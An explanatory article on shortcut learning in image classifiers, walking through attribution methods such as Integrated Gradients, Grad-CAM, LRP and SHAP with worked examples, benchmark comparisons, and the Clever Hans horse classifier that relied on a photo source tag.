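# Shortcut learning in neural networks revealed by attribution methods

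## What shortcuts are and why neural networks learn them

In the early 1900s, Wilhelm von Osten exhibited a horse in Germany, Clever Hans, that he said could do arithmetic and tap out the answers with his hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst reported in *Clever Hans* that the horse got number cards right 98% of the time when the questioner knew the answer and 8% of the time when the questioner did not. When Hans wore large blinders, he answered 89% of questions correctly if he could see the questioner, but only 2 out of 35 if he could not. He was responding to a slight upward jerk of the head that questioners made unknowingly when his taps reached the right number.

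A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. One that classifies images takes in a picture and outputs a label such as "cow". Sometimes the label is right because of a background, a caption or a watermark, and the animal contributes little. One classifier from 2019, for example, recognised horses by a source tag on the photograph. Researchers call a correct prediction made for a wrong reason a Clever Hans effect. They have found several cases using attribution methods, which score each part of an image by its contribution to the model's output.

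A shortcut is a decision rule that works on the training data, and on test data like it, but fails when an incidental cue changes. A spurious cue is an image feature that correlates with the label in the data but is not part of what the label means, such as grass in photos of cows. A core feature is part of the target object, such as the cow's outline or horns. Shortcuts usually show up under a distribution shift, when the data a model is given differs from its training data.

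### What training rewards

To train a classifier, engineers give it labelled pictures and adjust the weights to reduce its average error,

(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where xᵢ is one of n pictures, yᵢ its label, f(xᵢ) the classifier's output, and ℓ a penalty that grows as the output departs from the label. The label is a single word for the whole picture. Nothing in the sum marks which pixels belong to the cow, so a rule based on the grass and a rule based on the cow score the same wherever they give the same answers. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, wrote that minimising training error leads machines into "recklessly absorbing all the correlations found in training data".

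Networks learn some correlations more readily than others. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a cue's predictivity from its availability. Predictivity is the probability that a guess from the cue alone is right, and availability is how easily the network can extract the cue from the input. They generated artificial data with a core feature of 90% predictivity and a rival cue of lower predictivity, then amplified the rival. When the rival had 85% predictivity and was amplified 64-fold, networks relied on it more than a statistically optimal classifier would. Linear models showed little of this bias, but one hidden layer with a nonlinear activation was enough to produce it.

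Hermann and colleagues found the same thing with simple pictures in which the colour of a circle was one cue and the colour of a square was the other. A standard image network, ResNet-18, tended to rely on the colour of the larger shape even when it was the less reliable cue. Networks may often rely on backgrounds partly because a background usually fills more of a photograph than the animal does. Properties other than size also make a cue easy to learn. When Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, gave networks several cues that predicted the label equally well, the networks still favoured simple ones such as colour. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a cue also becomes more available as its correlation with the label gets stronger, so availability and reliability are not fully independent.

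### Cows and camels

Arjovsky and colleagues use a thought experiment that has become standard, in which most cows stand in green pasture and most camels in desert. Take 1,000 training pictures, 500 of each animal, with 95% of the cows on grass and 95% of the camels on sand. That makes 475 cows on grass and 25 on sand, 475 camels on sand and 25 on grass. (The rate is a normal one for this problem: *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021) uses 95%, 97% and 99%.)

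The rule "grass means cow, sand means camel" ignores the animal but still gets 950 of the 1,000 pictures right. Its accuracy on any set of pictures is the share in which the background matches the animal, so it scores 95% on similar test data, 50% when each animal appears equally often on each background, and zero on the mismatched pictures alone. The table compares it with two other hypothetical rules. One is a mixture that gets every matched picture and 40% of the mismatched ones right. The other uses the animal's shape and is right 97% of the time on any background.

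| Rule | Similar test data (95% matched) | Balanced backgrounds (50% matched) | Mismatched pictures only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background only | 95% | 50% | 0% |
| Mixture of background and shape | 97% | 70% | 40% |
| Shape only | 97% | 97% | 97% |

An ordinary held-out test gives only the results in the column for similar data. Developers set aside a random part of their collection before training and score the model on it afterwards. Because the split is random, the part they set aside has the same 95% match between animal and ground. The mixture and the shape rule therefore get the same score. A shape rule with 94% accuracy everywhere would score lower than the background rule, and a developer who chose by test score would keep the wrong model. A bigger test set from the same source would only measure the misleading figure more precisely. Arjovsky and colleagues blame the shuffling, which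 destroys the evidence of how the data vary from source to source. If 80% of the cows in one country's pictures stand on grass and 90% in another's, that difference is a sign that the link with grass is unstable.

A rule based on shape alone would label all 1,000 pictures correctly, including the 50 exceptions, but the background can still influence a network trained on them. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) studied this easy case with linear classifiers in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* and found two reasons why the background keeps its influence.

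The simpler reason is that the network learns the background early in training and loses it slowly. If the background has the value +B when it agrees with the label and −B when it does not, and p is the match rate, then the push on the background's weight in the first steps is the average pB − (1 − p)B = (2p − 1)B, because every picture has about the same loss. This is 0.9B when p = 0.95 and zero when the backgrounds are balanced. Later steps tend to remove this weight, but their gradients shrink as the loss falls. The background's share of the output, relative to that of the shape, fades only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is training time, so halving it requires squaring the training time.

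The other reason networks learn shortcuts is that gradient descent, the usual training procedure, tends towards solutions with small weights. Nagarajan and colleagues observed that a classifier needs larger weights the more real pictures it must separate by their core features. Sorting 950 pictures by background and only the 50 exceptions by shape therefore takes smaller weights than sorting all 1,000 by shape.

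*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses a two-layer nonlinear network, which is a step closer to a modern image network than a linear classifier is. The true signal is the exclusive-or of two inputs, while the spurious cue is a single input and so easier to learn. The paper proves that the network learns the cue first, exponentially fast, and that the cue then suppresses the signal, even with about as much data as would be enough to learn the signal without the cue. Accuracy tends to 100% on matched examples and to zero on mismatched ones, as it would under the background-only rule. The proof requires the share of mismatched examples to shrink towards zero as the dimension of the data grows. For a fixed share, such as the 5% in the cow and camel pictures, LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that the network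 eventually learns the signal as well, without forgetting the cue, which would be closer to the mixture.

These results complicate attempts to define a spurious cue by statistics alone. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) defines a feature as spurious if it adds information about the label, beyond what the core feature gives, in training but not in deployment. But when shape fully determines the label, the background adds no information in training either, so the definition would not count it as spurious even though classifiers demonstrably use it. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the field still has no unified formal definition.

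### The taxonomy of decision rules

The term shortcut learning goes back to Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They used it for a range of failures that earlier work had described as dataset bias, covariate shift or the Clever Hans effect, and they placed shortcuts within a nested set of decision rules. The largest set contains every possible rule, most of them useless. Some of these rules fit the training data, and some of those also succeed on held-out data from the same distribution. The smallest set contains the intended solution, which still works when the distribution changes. A shortcut is a rule that succeeds on the held-out data but is not the intended solution.

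Geirhos and colleagues demonstrate shortcut learning with pictures of stars and moons. In training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A small fully connected network classified new pictures well when the shapes kept these positions, but dropped to random guessing when they did not. At least three rules would have passed the held-out test: classifying by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the choice of intended solution is "clearly in the eye of the beholder". A convolutional network could not have taken the positional shortcut because its design makes it largely insensitive to position, so the shortcuts a network can learn depend on its architecture as well as its data.

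The nesting makes it easy to tell a shortcut from ordinary overfitting. An overfitted model has learned peculiarities of its training pictures and does badly on new pictures from the same source, so it fails the held-out test that a model using a shortcut passes. In an adversarial attack, somebody computes a change to the input, often too small to see, to make a given model fail, whereas a shortcut can fail on an unaltered picture, such as one of a cow on a beach. Adversarial changes often alter fine patterns that do predict the label, so Geirhos and colleagues regard adversarial examples as at least partly a consequence of shortcut learning.

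### Context and the crosswalk

Legitimate use of context is much harder to separate from a shortcut. *Context in object detection* (2025), a literature review, describes how surroundings help identify a partly hidden object and reduce false detections. In *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025) argue against treating every link between object and background as spurious. In one of their examples, CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, labelled a tight crop of a car "plug" with 46% confidence, but labelled the whole picture "car" with 80%. In another, context led to an error. CLIP labelled a crop of an apple "apple" with 99% confidence, but labelled the whole picture "tennis ball" with 89%. Dependence on context is also a matter of degree. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) reports that recognition falls steadily as the background becomes less related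 to the object.

A crosswalk helps show the difference between sound use of context and a shortcut, because it does make a pedestrian more likely. Suppose pedestrians appear in 30% of street pictures with a crosswalk and 3% of those without. If a blurred shape is five times more likely to appear when a pedestrian is present, seeing it should yield a probability of about 68% at the crosswalk and 13% elsewhere. For a clear view that is a thousand times more likely when a pedestrian is present, the probabilities are 99.8% and 97%. A sound rule therefore relies on the crosswalk when the view is poor and hardly at all when it is clear. A model using a shortcut answers according to the crosswalk whatever the view, so it reports a pedestrian on a plainly empty crossing and misses one in full sight halfway down the block. An intervention, which is a deliberate change to the input, can distinguish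 the two. The answer should change if the pedestrian is removed and the crosswalk kept, but not if the crosswalk is removed and a clearly visible pedestrian remains.

The 30% and 3% apply to one particular city, and in a place where people cross anywhere, even the sound rule would make mistakes on blurred figures. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, surveyed the research literature and found very few papers that use a causal definition of "spurious". Researchers instead ask whether a correlation is relevant to the task, whether it generalises, whether a human would use it, and whether it does harm. The crosswalk is relevant, and human drivers watch for it too. Whether it generalises depends on the city, and whether it does harm depends on how the model treats people who cross elsewhere. Whether the crosswalk counts as a spurious cue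 therefore depends more on how a model uses it in a given setting than on the cue itself.

### Models that also process text

Vision-language models process images and text together. Some, like CLIP, score how well a caption fits a picture, and can classify an animal by comparing the scores for "a photo of a cow" and "a photo of a camel". Others answer questions about a picture in words. Both kinds can learn visual shortcuts. Janouskova and colleagues cite evidence that vision-language models rely on backgrounds, though less than ordinary classifiers do.

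Models that answer questions about images can also be right for the wrong reason by relying on a language prior, a tendency to answer from the wording of a question without using the image. For example, "yellow" is a good guess for the colour of a banana even without the picture. Geirhos and colleagues mention networks that wrote plausible captions without access to the image, and others that answered questions about a film they had never received. Such answers lack visual grounding, the dependence of an answer on the relevant content of the image. An answer based on a visual shortcut also lacks it, because it depends on the wrong part of the image. Replacing the picture with a blank one helps distinguish the two faults, because an answer based only on the wording will not change. An attribution map cannot show a cue in the question, because it displays scores only over the image.

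## How attribution methods score the parts of an image

An attribution method takes one picture and one output of a network, usually the score for a class before the network turns its scores into probabilities. This output is f(x), where x = (x₁, …, x_d) lists the picture's d input values, and the method returns one number for each value. A colour pixel has three values, so researchers combine its three numbers into one and draw the results over the picture as an attribution map, also called a saliency map or heatmap.

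There are dozens of attribution methods, and they often disagree. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They trace much of the disagreement to assumptions that users rarely see, such as what it means for a feature to be absent.

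A network with three inputs is enough to show this. Suppose a cow detector receives the amount of grass x₁, the strength of a cow-like outline x₂, and a tag in the corner of the photograph x₃. It has two hidden units and one output:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 3), h₂ = ReLU(x₃), f = 2h₁ + 3h₂.

ReLU(u) equals u when u is positive and zero otherwise. The −3 is a bias, a constant that acts as a threshold here, so grass and outline count only to the extent that their sum exceeds 3. For a picture with x = (4, 2, 1), h₁ is 3, h₂ is 1, and the score is 6 + 3 = 9.

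### Gradients and Integrated Gradients

The simplest attribution is the gradient ∂f/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the score changes when xᵢ changes slightly. One backward pass through the network computes all d gradients. In the cow detector they are 2 for the grass, 2 for the outline and 3 for the tag. The tag has the largest gradient, although it contributes only 3 of the 9 points, because a gradient measures sensitivity without accounting for how much of the feature is present.

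Multiplying each gradient by its input accounts for the amount of each input and gives 8, 4 and 3. These add up to 15, well over the actual score, because the multiplication does not account for the threshold. The first three units of grass and outline added nothing to the score.

Gradients can also miss a feature completely. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat after that. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though the input made all the difference to the output. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline x′, such as a black image, to the picture x:

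IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dt.

Here t is the position on the line, from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the picture. The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. Completeness follows from the chain rule. At each point on the line, the gradients multiplied by the displacements (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) sum to the rate at which f changes with t, and integrating that rate gives the total change.

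With a baseline of zeros, the cow detector's h₁ stays off for the first half of the line. The gradient for grass is therefore 0 over the first half and 2 over the second, an average of 1, so the grass scores 4 × 1 = 4. The outline scores 2 and the tag 3, for a total of 9. On real networks, a sum approximates the integral. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps are usually enough to come within 5% of the integral, and they advise developers to check that the scores add up to the difference between the network's outputs for the image and the baseline.

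The choice of baseline matters because any pixel that equals the baseline scores zero, due to the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ). With a black baseline, the letters of a black caption would score zero, however much the classifier depended on them.

### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM applies gradients at a later stage of the network. A convolutional network turns a picture into a stack of feature maps, which are coarse grids that each respond to a learned pattern. Grad-CAM scores the cells of the last stack. If Aₖ(p) is the value of feature map k at position p, and Z is the number of positions, then

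wₖ = (1/Z) Σₚ ∂f/∂Aₖ(p), M(p) = ReLU(Σₖ wₖAₖ(p)).

The weight wₖ is the average effect of feature map k on the class score. M(p) is the weighted sum of the feature maps at p, with negative sums set to zero. Software then stretches M to the size of the picture. The resulting map takes little compute and is smooth but coarse. If the last grid is 7 × 7 and the picture is 224 pixels wide, each cell covers 32 × 32 pixels, so a small tag and the hoof next to it may share a cell.

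Averaging the gradient over positions can also erase evidence. Suppose a network has one feature map with two positions. The map's value is 4 on the cow and 1 on the grass, and the gradient is +1 on the cow and −1 on the grass. The average gradient is zero, so Grad-CAM scores both positions zero. HiResCAM, one of many variants that Sarpong and Commey describe, skips the averaging and would give 4 on the cow and −1 on the grass.

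### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the requirement that the pixel scores sum to the output. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, who used LRP to examine the horse classifier, write it as Σₚ Rₚ = f(x), where Rₚ is the relevance of pixel p. The method assigns the whole score to the output and works backwards one layer at a time. At each step it divides a neuron's relevance among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to their contributions:

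Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) Rⱼ.

Rⱼ is the relevance of neuron j in the higher layer, and zᵢⱼ is the contribution of neuron i to neuron j, typically i's activation multiplied by the weight between them. The sum in the denominator runs over all the neurons k that feed j.

In the cow detector, h₁ contributed 6 points and h₂ contributed 3, so those are their relevances. Of the 6 units that entered h₁, grass supplied 4 and the outline 2, so they receive 4 and 2. The tag receives all 3 from h₂, which brings the total to 9.

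Integrated Gradients gave the same three scores. With a baseline of zeros, the two methods always agree in a network that has a single hidden layer of ReLUs and no positive biases, but deeper networks can separate them. Sundararajan and colleagues compare

ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) and ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)),

which have the same output for every input. At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, Integrated Gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both. LRP gives 1.5 and −0.5 for the first network but 2 and −1 for the second, because the bias sits in a different layer. They consider this a defect, since training could arrive at either version by chance. It may matter less to somebody who is debugging one particular network and wants to know about its internal steps as well.

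LRP is a family of rules, and engineers often use different ones in different layers. The ε rule adds a small constant to the denominator to keep it away from zero. The αβ rule treats positive and negative contributions separately, with weights α and β that sum to 1. Setting α = 1 and β = 0 uses only the positive contributions. *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) identifies the αβ rule and the γ rule, which amplifies positive weights, as the ones that guarantee an exact total.

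Even the treatment of the bias changes the scores. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) includes the bias in the denominator of its ε rule. For h₁ the denominator would then be 4 + 2 − 3 = 3, and (ignoring ε) grass and outline would score 8 and 4, the same as under gradient times input. The bias would receive the remaining −6, which the map does not show.

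### Covering parts of the picture

Occlusion needs no access to the inside of the network. Somebody covers a patch with a neutral value, runs the network again and records the fall in the score:

φₚ = f(x) − f(x with patch p covered).

Setting the grass to zero turns h₁ off and lowers the cow detector's output from 9 to 3, so the grass scores 6. Removing the outline leaves h₁ at 1 and lowers the output to 5, so the outline scores 4. Removing the tag lowers the output by 3. The three scores add up to 13, more than the original output of 9, because the effects of the grass and the outline overlap. Removing both lowers the output by 6, but their separate scores add up to 10.

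SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations, handles the overlap with a formula from game theory. It considers every order in which the parts could be added to an empty picture, and averages what each part adds when its turn comes:

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

S is a set of parts that does not contain i, |S| is the number of parts in it, and v(S) is the network's score when only those parts are present. The fraction is the probability that exactly the parts in S come before i in a random order. Grass adds 2 points if it comes first and 6 if it comes after the outline, so it gets the average, 4. The outline adds nothing if it comes first and 4 if it comes second, so it gets 2. An exact calculation needs 2^d scores for d parts, which Sarpong and Commey call generally infeasible beyond about 20 features. For images, users therefore group pixels into patches and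 score only a sample of the combinations.

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, covers random combinations of patches and fits a linear formula to the results. The formula is g(z) = φ₀ + Σᵢ φᵢzᵢ, where zᵢ is 1 if patch i is visible and 0 if it is covered, and φᵢ is the patch's score. LIME chooses the values that minimise

Σ_z π(z)[f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g),

where f(z) is the network's score for the covered picture, π(z) gives more weight to combinations close to the original, and Ω(g) penalises complicated formulas. Leaving out the penalty and weighting all eight combinations equally, the cow detector's parts score 4, 2 and 3. As the weight shifts to combinations with at most one part covered, the scores move towards 6, 4 and 3, the occlusion scores. SHAP values are also the solution of a regression like this one, with a particular choice of π.

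| Method | Grass (x₁ = 4) | Outline (x₂ = 2) | Tag (x₃ = 1) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| Gradient times input | 8 | 4 | 3 | 15 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 4 | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| LRP, bias left out of the denominator | 4 | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| Occlusion | 6 | 4 | 3 | 13 |
| SHAP | 4 | 2 | 3 | 9 |

All six methods give the tag a score of 3, because it acts alone and its value happens to be 1, but it ranks first by gradient, second by LRP and last by occlusion. SHAP matches LRP only because of the numbers chosen. If the threshold were 4, LRP would still divide the credit for h₁ two to one, but SHAP would divide it equally, because neither grass nor outline could pass the threshold alone.

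Redundant cues are a bigger problem when looking for shortcuts. Suppose a detector outputs x₁ + x₂, capped at 1, and both inputs equal 1 in a picture. Covering either input leaves the output unchanged, and both gradients are zero. If one input is a tag, occlusion and gradients would therefore give it a score of zero, even though the tag alone is enough to produce the output. Integrated Gradients and SHAP give each input a score of one half.

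### Attention weights

Transformers, the networks inside most current vision-language models, cut a picture into patches and represent each patch as a list of numbers called a token. In an attention step, the network updates each token with a weighted sum over other tokens. Following Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *See What You Are Told*, the update to token i is

Σⱼ aᵢⱼ xⱼW,

where xⱼ is token j, W is a learned matrix, and aᵢⱼ is the attention weight. The weights for each i are positive and sum to 1. They are easy to draw over a picture, and the drawing looks just like an attribution map.

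Token j contributes the whole product aᵢⱼxⱼW, and the attention weight aᵢⱼ is only one factor in it. A token with a weight of 0.6 and a vector of length 0.1 adds 0.06, which is less than the 0.2 added by a token with a weight of 0.1 and a vector of length 2. Something similar happens in vision-language models. Kang and colleagues found that these models give high attention to certain image tokens unrelated to the word being processed. In one picture, the same irrelevant patches stood out whether the word was "knife" or "cup". Removing such tokens did not hurt the models' performance. *VisiPruner* (2025) reports that the vectors the weights multiply are much smaller for these tokens than for others.

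An attention weight also has no sign, so it cannot separate evidence for an answer from evidence against it. An image classifier computes its attention before it scores the classes, so the weights are the same for "cow" as for "camel". Information also travels by other routes, including a direct connection that carries each token forward unchanged. Sundararajan and colleagues objected in 2017 that attention gives an incomplete picture for this reason. Sarpong and Commey add that quite different attention patterns can produce nearly identical predictions.

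Attention rollout, a common fix, multiplies the attention weights of successive layers and accounts for residual connections, but it still ignores the value vectors and the class being predicted. AttnLRP extends LRP to transformers. According to *HiLRP* (2026), its rules for attention and normalisation preserve the total relevance through a transformer block.

### What a map leaves open

A map shows where the high-scoring parts of an image are, but not necessarily which of their features the network uses. If the flank of a cow has a high score, the network may be using its colour, its texture or its edge, and the map could look the same in all three cases. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not address interactions between features or the logic of the network. For example, the LRP scores of 4, 2 and 3 don't show that grass and outline share a threshold.

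A high score also does not prove that the feature was informative in training. Suppose x₁ is the brightness of an animal, which depends on its species and the weather, and x₂ is the brightness of the sky, which depends only on the weather. A good classifier would use x₁ − x₂ to cancel out the weather. The gradients for the animal and the sky are then equal in size and opposite in sign, even though the sky's brightness alone carries no information about the species. *Feature salience* (2026) argues more generally that attribution scores depend on how much a structure stands out visually, and that some uses of attribution may have succeeded because their targets happened to be conspicuous.

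### Deletion and insertion tests

Faithfulness is the degree to which a map reflects what changes the model's output. The deletion test removes the parts of a picture in order, highest score first, and records the output after each removal. If the map is faithful, the output should fall quickly, so a small area under the curve of recorded outputs is good. The insertion test adds the parts in the same order to a blank or blurred picture, so a large area is good.

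The deletion and insertion tests can favour different maps, even for the cow detector. Deleting parts in LRP's order (grass, tag, outline) takes the output from 9 to 3, 0 and 0. Occlusion's order (grass, outline, tag) gives 3, 3 and 0, so LRP does better on deletion. Occlusion does better on insertion, where its order gives 2, 6 and 9 and LRP's gives 2, 5 and 9. Sarpong and Commey cite evidence of the same problem in real comparisons, where the method that ranks highest on one measure often ranks lowest on another.

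Deleted pixels also have to be replaced with something. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) still reports both scores, and fills the gaps with the average colour. It deletes the least relevant pixels first, so a good map should keep the output high for longer. But the output may fall simply because a picture full of grey holes is unlike anything in the training data. ROAR ("remove and retrain") avoids this by training a new network on the altered pictures. It takes a lot of computation, and Arras and colleagues object that it no longer tests the original model. This objection seems serious for shortcuts, because the new network might learn a cue that the original did not use.

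### Benchmarks with a known answer

Another way to judge a map is to compare it with the region the network used, but this is rarely possible with ordinary photographs. If a classifier recognises cows by the grass, a correct map will highlight the grass and will look wrong when compared with the cow's outline.

Arras and colleagues built CLEVR-XAI, an early benchmark that largely avoids the problem. A network answers questions about computer-generated scenes of 3 to 10 geometric objects on a plain grey surface. The benchmark has 10,000 images, 39,761 simple questions about one object ("What material is the tiny cyan sphere?") and 100,000 complex ones. The background carries no information, and the network answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly, so a good map should concentrate on the object the question is about. Arras and colleagues also checked colour questions separately, because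 a network can answer them only from the object itself, and got much the same results.

They used two measures. Mass accuracy is the share of the total relevance that lies inside the object's mask, the exact set of pixels it occupies. Rank accuracy takes the K highest-scoring pixels, where K is the size of the mask, and counts the share that lies inside. These are the averages for simple questions that the network answered correctly:

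| Method | Mass accuracy | Rank accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| Gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 |

The ranking deserves some caution because Arras and colleagues chose the best settings for each method on the benchmark itself, which a user with an unknown shortcut could not do. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients would have scored only 0.27 on both measures, and LRP did very poorly with the ε rule in every layer. Samek is also one of the inventors of LRP. Grad-CAM scored poorly partly because many objects were small, and its rank accuracy rose to 0.55 for large ones. Still, the benchmark shows that the choice of method and settings can decide whether a map highlights a small object at all, which matters for detecting shortcuts because many spurious cues are small.

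Later benchmarks have mostly extended CLEVR-XAI rather than replacing it. *AGOP as Explanation* (2026) still uses its scenes, along with XAI-TRIS, a newer synthetic benchmark. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places shapes, some of them very small, on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books. *XAI-Units* (2025) provides handmade models for tabular data, so the correct score for every input is known exactly, but for images it also relies on masks. According to *Feature salience*, a target that stands out, such as an artificial lesion added to a medical scan, can make a method look better than it is.

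*Extremal Contours* (2025) returns to photographs, applying mass and rank accuracy to 200 of them, and *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) uses 1,000 to compare 13 methods on 8 networks. Both score maps against human annotations of the object, so they again penalise a map that correctly shows a shortcut. *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2026) handles this better by starting with regions that experts marked on X-rays, editing each region, and keeping only the cases in which the edit shows that the region drives the model's answer.

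### From a map to a shortcut

The same combination of map and edit is the basis for finding shortcuts in practice, with one more step to measure the damage.

1. **Use maps to find a candidate.** Researchers look at the maps for many pictures of a class and note any region outside the object that keeps scoring highly. Software can help by grouping similar maps.
2. **Test the candidate with an intervention.** They remove the suspected cue from pictures that have it, add it to pictures of other classes, and see whether the output changes. Lapuschkin and colleagues did both with the source tag on the horse photographs. It helps to cover a patch of the same size elsewhere as a control, since any unnatural patch may lower the score.
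3. **Measure accuracy on data without the correlation.** A few edited pictures can establish that a network uses a cue, but not how many errors this causes. Pictures with balanced backgrounds, like those in the cow and camel example, can show that. New data may also be harder for unrelated reasons, such as a different camera, so a drop in accuracy is convincing evidence of a shortcut only when an intervention has already implicated the cue.

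## The horse classifier that read a source tag

PASCAL VOC 2007 is a collection of 9,963 photographs that researchers used for years to compare image classifiers. Its labels record which of 20 kinds of object, such as horses, boats and people, appear in each picture. Lapuschkin and colleagues tested two classifiers on it and used LRP maps, which divide the score for an image among its pixels, to see what each classifier relied on.

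One was a neural network trained first on the much larger ImageNet collection and then on PASCAL pictures. The other, which used the source tag, was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that is not a neural network. It describes small patches of a greyscale picture by the directions of their edges, compares them with 256 typical patterns, and records the results as a long list of numbers. A separate linear classifier for each kind of object turns the list into a score.

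The table gives their average precision, which is 100% if every picture with the object ranks above every picture without it.

| Class | Fisher vector classifier | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Horse | 80.5% | 81.6% |
| Boat | 70.9% | 77.2% |
| Aeroplane | 79.1% | 88.1% |
| Dog | 42.3% | 76.2% |
| Mean of all 20 classes | 60.0% | 72.1% |

The network was clearly better overall, but the difference on horses was not statistically significant, so someone who wanted only a horse detector would have had little reason to prefer either classifier.

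In the network's map, the high scores lay on the horse and its rider, while in the Fisher vector classifier's map they were concentrated in the lower left corner, on a line of text giving the source of the photograph. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag at the bottom or bottom left, and all of those pictures came from the same horse-themed website. Nobody had noticed this in almost a decade of using the benchmark.

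### Cutting the tag out and pasting it in

Lapuschkin and colleagues then removed the tag from a horse picture, and the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised a horse. The high scores in the corner disappeared from its map, and the rest of the map stayed the same. The network's output hardly changed, which suggests that the edit had not spoiled the picture in some other way. They also pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a green meadow. The Fisher vector classifier had correctly detected no horse in the original picture, but it detected one after the tag was added.

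These demonstrations use individual pictures, so the researchers also split all the horse pictures in the test set into those with and without a tag. The Fisher vector classifier found a considerably larger share of the tagged horses than of the untagged ones, while the tag made little difference to the network. The tagged pictures shared a source and might have been easier for some other reason, but then the network should have done better on them too.

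The same comparison would have been misleading about hurdles. Many of the untagged horse pictures came from show-jumping events, and both classifiers did better when a hurdle was present. According to the maps, the Fisher vector classifier used the hurdles, but the network's scores lay on the horse, seen from the front in mid-jump, and on the rider's knees. The network did better on these pictures because the hurdles happened to appear with a pose it recognised easily.

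Lapuschkin and colleagues offer two explanations for the difference between the classifiers. First, the Fisher vector classifier describes the whole picture and then seven parts of it separately, so text that always appears near the same corner gets its own entries in the resulting list of numbers. Second, the PASCAL collection is small and not very varied, while the network had learned from ImageNet, whose 1,000 categories include zebras and sorrel horses. Both explanations are plausible, but the comparison cannot separate them because the classifiers differed in both design and training data.

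The Fisher vector classifier also had a problem with boats, which it recognised mainly by the water in the lower part of the picture. Boats below the horizon often received negative scores because they hid some of the water. The classifier labelled a shipwreck on dry land "aeroplane".

### Spectral Relevance Analysis

A tag on a fifth of the horse pictures cannot explain an average precision of 80% by itself, so the classifier must have had other ways of recognising the rest. Finding them by looking at maps one at a time is slow. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which groups similar maps by computer:

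1. Compute an LRP map for every picture of a class.
2. Shrink the maps to the same coarse grid, such as 20 × 20 cells, by adding up the scores in each cell.
3. Link each map to the few maps most similar to it, and find groups of maps with many links among themselves.
4. Use the eigenvalues of the network of links to judge how many distinct groups there are.
5. Look at the pictures and maps in each group, and decide whether the cue they share is a legitimate one.

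The fourth step relies on a matrix called the graph Laplacian, L = D − W. The entry wᵢⱼ of W is 1 if maps i and j have a link and 0 otherwise, and D is a diagonal matrix with the number of links of each map. If u assigns a number to every map, then entry i of Lu is

Σⱼ wᵢⱼ(uᵢ − uⱼ).

This is zero for every map if u is constant within each group and no links run between groups. An eigenvalue of L is a number by which L scales some nonzero u, so L has one eigenvalue of zero for each completely separate group.

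Take six maps, three with high scores on a tag and three on a rider, and link each map to the other two of its kind. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 and 3. The two zeros and the jump after them, called an eigengap, indicate two groups. If one stray link joins a tag map to a rider map, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.44, 3, 3, 3 and 4.56. There is only one true zero now, but the eigengap is still after the second value. Real maps rarely form completely separate groups, so researchers look for a few small eigenvalues followed by a gap. (Lapuschkin and colleagues used a normalised version of L, which allows comparisons between classes of different sizes.)

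For the horse maps of the Fisher vector classifier, there were clear gaps after the third and fourth eigenvalues. The analysis identified four strategies:

- detecting a horse and rider
- detecting a source tag in a portrait-format picture
- detecting hurdles and other surroundings of show jumping
- detecting a source tag in a landscape-format picture

The tag probably appears twice because shrinking pictures to the same square grid distorts it differently in tall and wide ones. When Lapuschkin and colleagues applied the same procedure to the photographs themselves, or to the network's maps, the eigenvalues indicated only one group. The groups therefore reflected what the Fisher vector classifier used, and sorting the photographs by appearance would not have revealed them.

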